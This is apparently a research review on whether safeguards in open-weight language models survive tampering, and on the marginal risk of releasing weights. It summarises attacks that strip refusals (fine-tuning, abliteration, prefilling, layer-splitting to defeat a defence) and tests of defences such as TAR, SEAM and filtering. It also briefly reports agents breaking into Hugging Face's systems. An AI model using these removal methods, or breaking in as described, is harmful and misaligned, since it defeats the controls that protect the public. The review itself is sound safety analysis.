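By the end of 2024, researchers were disputing how far to trust claims that safeguards were durable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used several case studies to show that small changes in an evaluation can change whether a defence appears to work. They accepted that durable safeguards might make attacks harder, but warned against relying too heavily on the methods then available. Qi also led the two earlier studies of how fine-tuning removes refusals.

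A later re-test by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They fine-tuned models protected by ten earlier defences at different learning rates, aiming for a score above 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the lowest rate, TAR still scored only about 31% when the test ended after 510 steps, so testing that rate alone would have made it look durable. At each of the four higher rates, the model passed 60% after an average of 126 steps or fewer.

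The strictest filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* also failed in this re-test. It reached only 48% in 510 steps at one learning rate, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at a higher one. Filtering still resisted longest at that higher rate, where none of the other nine defences lasted more than about 66 steps on average, but 126 steps is far short of 10,000.

The two results are hard to compare. The filtered model started the re-test at 41%, while the others started between 20% and 34%, so it needed a smaller gain to reach the same score. Rosati and colleagues also seem to have used the full set of questions, in which case a model could improve by learning to spot likely answers without learning any biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. The re-test is still a reason to treat the 10,000-step figure as the result of one set of attacks and not as a general property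 of the model.

According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand several hundred. Hossain and colleagues try to make such tests comparable with their benchmark, TamperBench, which runs nine attacks against each model: two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, six on harmful data, and one that perturbs the model's internal representations.

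The main test included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among its 21 models, and none of the five resisted all the attacks. TAR, one of the defences, did best in the worst case, where it lowered the harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the original. About eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's abilities and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning (from 0.35 to 0.26), but made no difference to the average result of malicious attacks.

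Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three undefended models, producing 21 more models to attack. On the two chat models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others ruined the Llama models' general abilities without preventing the attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness after attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

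Some of these defences did better against weaker attackers. The researchers limited the attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of the data harmful, and tuned the defences against it. One defence, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, no defence tuned in this way brought any model's score below 0.82. The weak attack resembles an API customer hiding a few harmful examples in a large upload, and a provider can enforce a limit on training steps. These defences may therefore be more useful for hosted models than for released weights, which most of them were meant to protect.

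### Attacks that involve no training

A defence against fine-tuning can also fail when the attacker uses another method, as when Kuo and colleagues used abliteration against SEAM and TAR in May 2026. They also tried *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

SEAM shows why the type of attack matters. It trains a model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers then damages its general ability so much that it isn't much use. Abliteration edits the weights without following a gradient, so it doesn't trigger this damage. After abliteration, a SEAM model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

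Prefilling was much weaker. In the main tests, it raised the success rate by at most nine percentage points on models with 8 billion weights. Smaller models were more vulnerable. On a SEAM model with 3 billion weights, the success rate rose from 3% to 20%.

Kuo and colleagues then built their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows the same plan as TAR but simulates a different attack. At each step, ART finds the layer where removing the refusal direction does the most damage, makes that edit, and trains the model to keep harmful answers unlikely after the edit. The table shows how often each attack produced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

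| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method helped most against the kind of attack it had simulated. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining the methods gave the best balance, but both attacks still succeeded often. The exact figures deserve some caution, because an earlier test in the same paper, on the same benchmark and the same type of model, gave 26% for abliteration against TAR rather than 83%. The two tests seem to have had different set-ups.

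*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (accepted at ICML 2026) argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. People who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and doesn't change any weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly states that there are many ways to compromise open-weight models and few ways to defend them.

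### Suppressing a behaviour and lacking a capability

These results make more sense if we distinguish a model that refuses to do something from one that lacks the knowledge to do it. A model that refuses usually still has the knowledge, so a few examples that all push it towards complying can be enough to undo the refusals. If a model never learned the subject, the attacker has to supply the facts. A text about one virus teaches it little about another, so the amount of data needed depends on how much knowledge is missing.

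O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why filtering toxic and harmful text from training data has not reliably made models harder to attack. Two other teams had tried this, and their filtered models sometimes resisted jailbreak prompts less well than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one team's models by fine-tuning, the filtered versions did not consistently resist better. They suggest that toxicity and willingness to comply are propensities, which a model can show without precise knowledge, while scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data. This is still a hypothesis, based on a handful of fairly small models.

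If it is right, filtering can't make refusals durable. Complying with a harmful request uses the same skill as answering any other question. A developer can't remove that skill from a useful assistant, so refusals have to depend on suppression.

TAR is a mixed case because it restricts knowledge the model has already learned. It can make that knowledge hard to recover with the kinds of fine-tuning it simulates during training, but the knowledge returned quickly when Rosati and colleagues re-tested TAR, which suggests that much of it was still in the model.

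A standard result about gradient descent, which Rosati and colleagues use in their analysis, helps to explain why absence may be harder to reverse. Let *d* be the distance from the released weights to weights that do the harmful task well, and let *L* measure how sharply the attacker's loss can curve. For a smooth loss and a suitable learning rate, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within

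(*L* × *d* / ε)²

steps. Doubling either *L* or *d* therefore multiplies the limit by four. One way to slow an attacker is to increase *L*, but an attacker can often reduce it again by rewriting the same model in a different form. When a model already has the suppressed ability, *d* tends to be small, because its weights are already close to ones that use it.

Filtering plausibly increases *d*, since the model has never been trained on the material. The attacker can't cover that distance without finding the missing information. This argument is suggestive rather than conclusive because the formula, like the one with the condition number, gives only an upper limit. A filtered model also retains general language and biology capabilities, so an attacker has far less to teach it than they would a model with random weights.

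Durable filtering would count less against the capability-transfer view than durable refusals would, because a person who adds missing knowledge to a model isn't removing a restriction.

### What would settle it

Better tests would need to give attackers a realistic budget, and the number of training steps is a poor way to set that budget. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more with few extra resources.

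They think good data may be the bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests, which cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, reportedly cost over $200,000. A genuinely dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble because it would take rarer expertise, but nobody knows how much capability a given amount of effort would recover. A useful test would therefore give independent teams computing power as well as the money and time to gather data, and let them combine methods. It would use models large enough to be dangerous if the defence failed.

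TamperBench can be used to test filtered models, but Hossain and colleagues have so far mostly tested refusals, so filtering has been scrutinised less by independent researchers than the defences that failed.

A proof could also cover attacks that nobody has tried, but the theorem by Rosati and colleagues favours the attacker. Their own defence greatly increases how much certain layers stretch their inputs, and adds other layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers hardly change. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the model break down. They proved that an attacker who understands the method can replace each layer with *k* layers that share the stretching, which reduces the largest stretch from *M* to at most

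*M*^(1/*k*)

If the defender sets *M* at 10,000, the attacker can reduce it to 100 by replacing each layer with two, or to 10 by replacing each with four. The attacker's model grows in proportion to *k*, so the defence still imposes a burden, but each increase in *k* removes much of the protection.

The theorem doesn't establish how much data an attacker needs to add knowledge that a model never had. A lower bound on that amount would give developers a defence they could rely on after release, at least for specialised knowledge. If independent teams instead added the missing knowledge to a large filtered model for a few thousand dollars, developers would have little left to protect after releasing the weights.

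## How much an attacker gains when safeguards are removed

If developers can do little to protect released weights, the next thing to ask is how much harm follows, and that depends on the comparison. An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains something over using the same model with its refusals intact. The developer who published the weights may also have given the attacker something that no other tool offered. If *U* stands for how far an attacker gets with a given tool, a simplified version of the two comparisons is

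gain from stripping = *U*(stripped model) − *U*(same model with safeguards)

marginal risk of release = *U*(stripped model) − *U*(best other means)

How much an attacker gains can depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. If ten equally capable uncensored models are already online, removing the safeguards from an eleventh makes it comply with requests it used to refuse, but adds little danger overall. If a model never refuses a certain task, removing its safeguards adds nothing for that task, though releasing the model may have added a lot.

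### The comparison as it stood in 2024

The term "marginal risk" comes into this debate largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define it as the additional risk to society from open models, relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. Their method adapts threat modelling from computer security and has six steps:

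1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They say that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, but they don't say that the six were wrong.

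They also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Older software could already produce such images, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000, but a fine-tuned open model lets people with no expertise make images of a specific person. Several such incidents had already caused clear harm.

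The judgement about vulnerabilities depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

In a report required by a presidential order, the US agency NTIA (2024) similarly compared policies aimed at open-weight models with measures that address the same risks more broadly. It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and simply accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring but did not rule out restrictions later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the report as saying that, even with perfect forecasts of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

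NTIA was right to warn that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. Open models can now do far more, and removing refusals can take a single command. Governments have started to test leading open models within weeks of release, which is roughly the monitoring NTIA wanted. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

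### A developer attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually report how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker won't use that version. They assume an attacker who has skilled staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

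The study used two separate kinds of fine-tuning. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% without much loss of general ability. The second tried to improve the model's abilities in biology, by training it on specialist tasks with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by training it on hacking puzzles.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a generous estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version.

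In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

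On one biology test, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' 20% or so. Removing the safeguards therefore gained the attacker a great deal. But once the researchers had got round other open models' refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts, those models scored within the margin of error of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so on this test the release added almost nothing to what was already available. The other three tests provoked few refusals.

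The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on the hardest puzzles slightly, by less than the statistical uncertainty. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely without hints. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and more hacking practice didn't fix them.

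OpenAI was judging its own model, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues had no capacity to fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated the rivals and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could have led them to understate the gain, since their training data was fairly small and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about open models in general, because a model far ahead of its rivals could add much more.

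### How far open models are behind

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it measures how long ago the leading closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. The estimate rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's.

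The true gap between open and closed models may be larger than the measured one. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, gives similar figures for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer estimate, from October 2026.

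| What was tested | Open model | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

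The tests differ, so the last row doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The lag may also change abruptly. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has measured in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps.

### What a short lag does to the argument

A short lag between closed and open models means that open releases add little risk only if attackers can already get the same capabilities from closed models despite the provider's monitoring and filters. The length of the lag doesn't show whether they can. If those safeguards hold, attackers get a capability on the day an equally capable open model comes out, and the marginal risk of that release could be large. If the safeguards are easy to bypass, the release adds much less.

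Comparing a release with other open models has a different weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If five developers in turn each raise the best open score by two points, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the score has risen by ten points in total. That is more than the eight-point gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

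AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar ability spreads without safeguards, but a four-month lag gives them little time. Published fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the threat from models searching for new vulnerabilities to be low. GLM-5.3 exploited known ones, but its success still gives some reason to doubt their assumption that defenders would stay ahead.

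Defenders benefit from open models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, and Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

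### What the refusals were preventing

An attacker also gains less from removing safeguards when the intact model would have complied anyway. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 openly malicious cyber requests, it refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks to build working exploits when the wording showed no malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

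Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was similar in this respect. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model. According to TechInformed's report of the results, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Its lack of ability limited it more than its safeguards did. It gained full control over what the target software would run in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with some of their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 on average.

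Removing the safeguards from either model, then, would seem to help an attacker little in building exploits. It would help more with openly malicious requests and with biology, but CAISI's figures don't measure that gain because CAISI left the refusals built into each model's weights in place.

### Counting modified models

Many people remove refusals from models, or at least publish models without them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users compressed these models and uploaded 8,164 further versions, many of which run on home computers. After an automated tool came out in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

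An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. The downloads were very unevenly distributed. The tenth most popular model had over 2.5 million, so the top ten must account for over 25 million, about a seventh of the total.

The two surveys are hard to compare because they cover different periods and 10a Labs counts originals separately from copies. Uncensored models don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of them.

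10a Labs also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. New projects became more common from mid-2025, around the time uncensored models became easier to install and before the jump in the supply of models. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

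None of these figures measures harm. One person can download the same model many times, and automated systems download models too. A project on GitHub may have no users. 10a Labs sorted the models and projects with a single pass by GPT-5 and did not check a sample by hand, so the 25% could be very inaccurate. About 41% of the modified models they found have only 3 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the models that AISI and CAISI tested. Most importantly, no count can show what users would have done without an uncensored model. For example, someone who used one to write a scam email might have written it unaided.

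The counts suggest that refusals in one developer's release do little to limit the total supply of models that comply. The image-generation incidents that Kapoor and colleagues describe are still stronger evidence of actual harm than anything in the surveys of language models.

### What this means for the three views

The evidence gives fairly good support to the capability-transfer view, which holds that the decision that matters is whether to release the weights. The hacking tests on gpt-oss and the exploit tasks given to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all measured abilities that refusals weren't holding back, so the attacker's gain came from the weights as released. The same evidence weakens the version of this view that sees little risk in release, because a release can give attackers substantial capabilities once open models are only months behind the frontier.

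A new category for tampering is most useful if refusals were preventing something. gpt-oss passed the biology test only after its refusals were removed, and refusals probably also block help with CAISI's openly malicious requests. As supporters of the category recommend, OpenAI assumed an attacker who can rewrite the weights and tested for that before release. Its study found that removing refusals produced a large gain on one test but a small marginal risk overall, so the category can be a sound guide to testing even when the attack does little extra damage.

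The causative view fits hosted fine-tuning best, so surveys of downloaded models don't bear on it directly. But the lag of open models behind closed ones limits what a hostile customer can gain. Someone who removes a closed model's safeguards through an API gets abilities that an open model may offer a few months later, and is subject to the provider's monitoring in the meantime. The attacker would gain most just after a large improvement in closed models, if the company offered fine-tuning for its newest models.

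### A trial that would measure the gain

Researchers could measure an attacker's gain directly in an *uplift trial*, by assigning people at random to different tools and comparing what they achieve. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies compared a model with a search engine. A trial to measure the effect of removing safeguards would compare a safeguarded model with a version of the same model without them.

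Four groups would cover both comparisons. Suppose that these shares of participants completed a safe stand-in for a dangerous task:

| Tool | Share who succeed (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Model with safeguards | 15% |
| Same model, stripped | 30% |
| Best uncensored model already available | 28% |

Stripping would then be worth 15 percentage points to an attacker, while the release would have added only two.

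Details of the trial's design could easily change the result. The second group would have to be allowed to use jailbreaks and innocent rewording, as real attackers do, or the trial would exaggerate the value of removing safeguards. Results might differ between novices and experts, since an expert can split a task into questions that no model would refuse. The task should also be practical where possible, because Kapoor and colleagues suspect that information isn't the main obstacle to a biological attack. The last row of the table would go out of date every few months.

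If the second and third groups did equally well, refusals would provide very little protection, and how easily people could remove them would hardly matter. If the results resembled the invented figures, refusals would be worth having, but one developer could not secure their benefit alone while people could download an uncensored model of similar ability.
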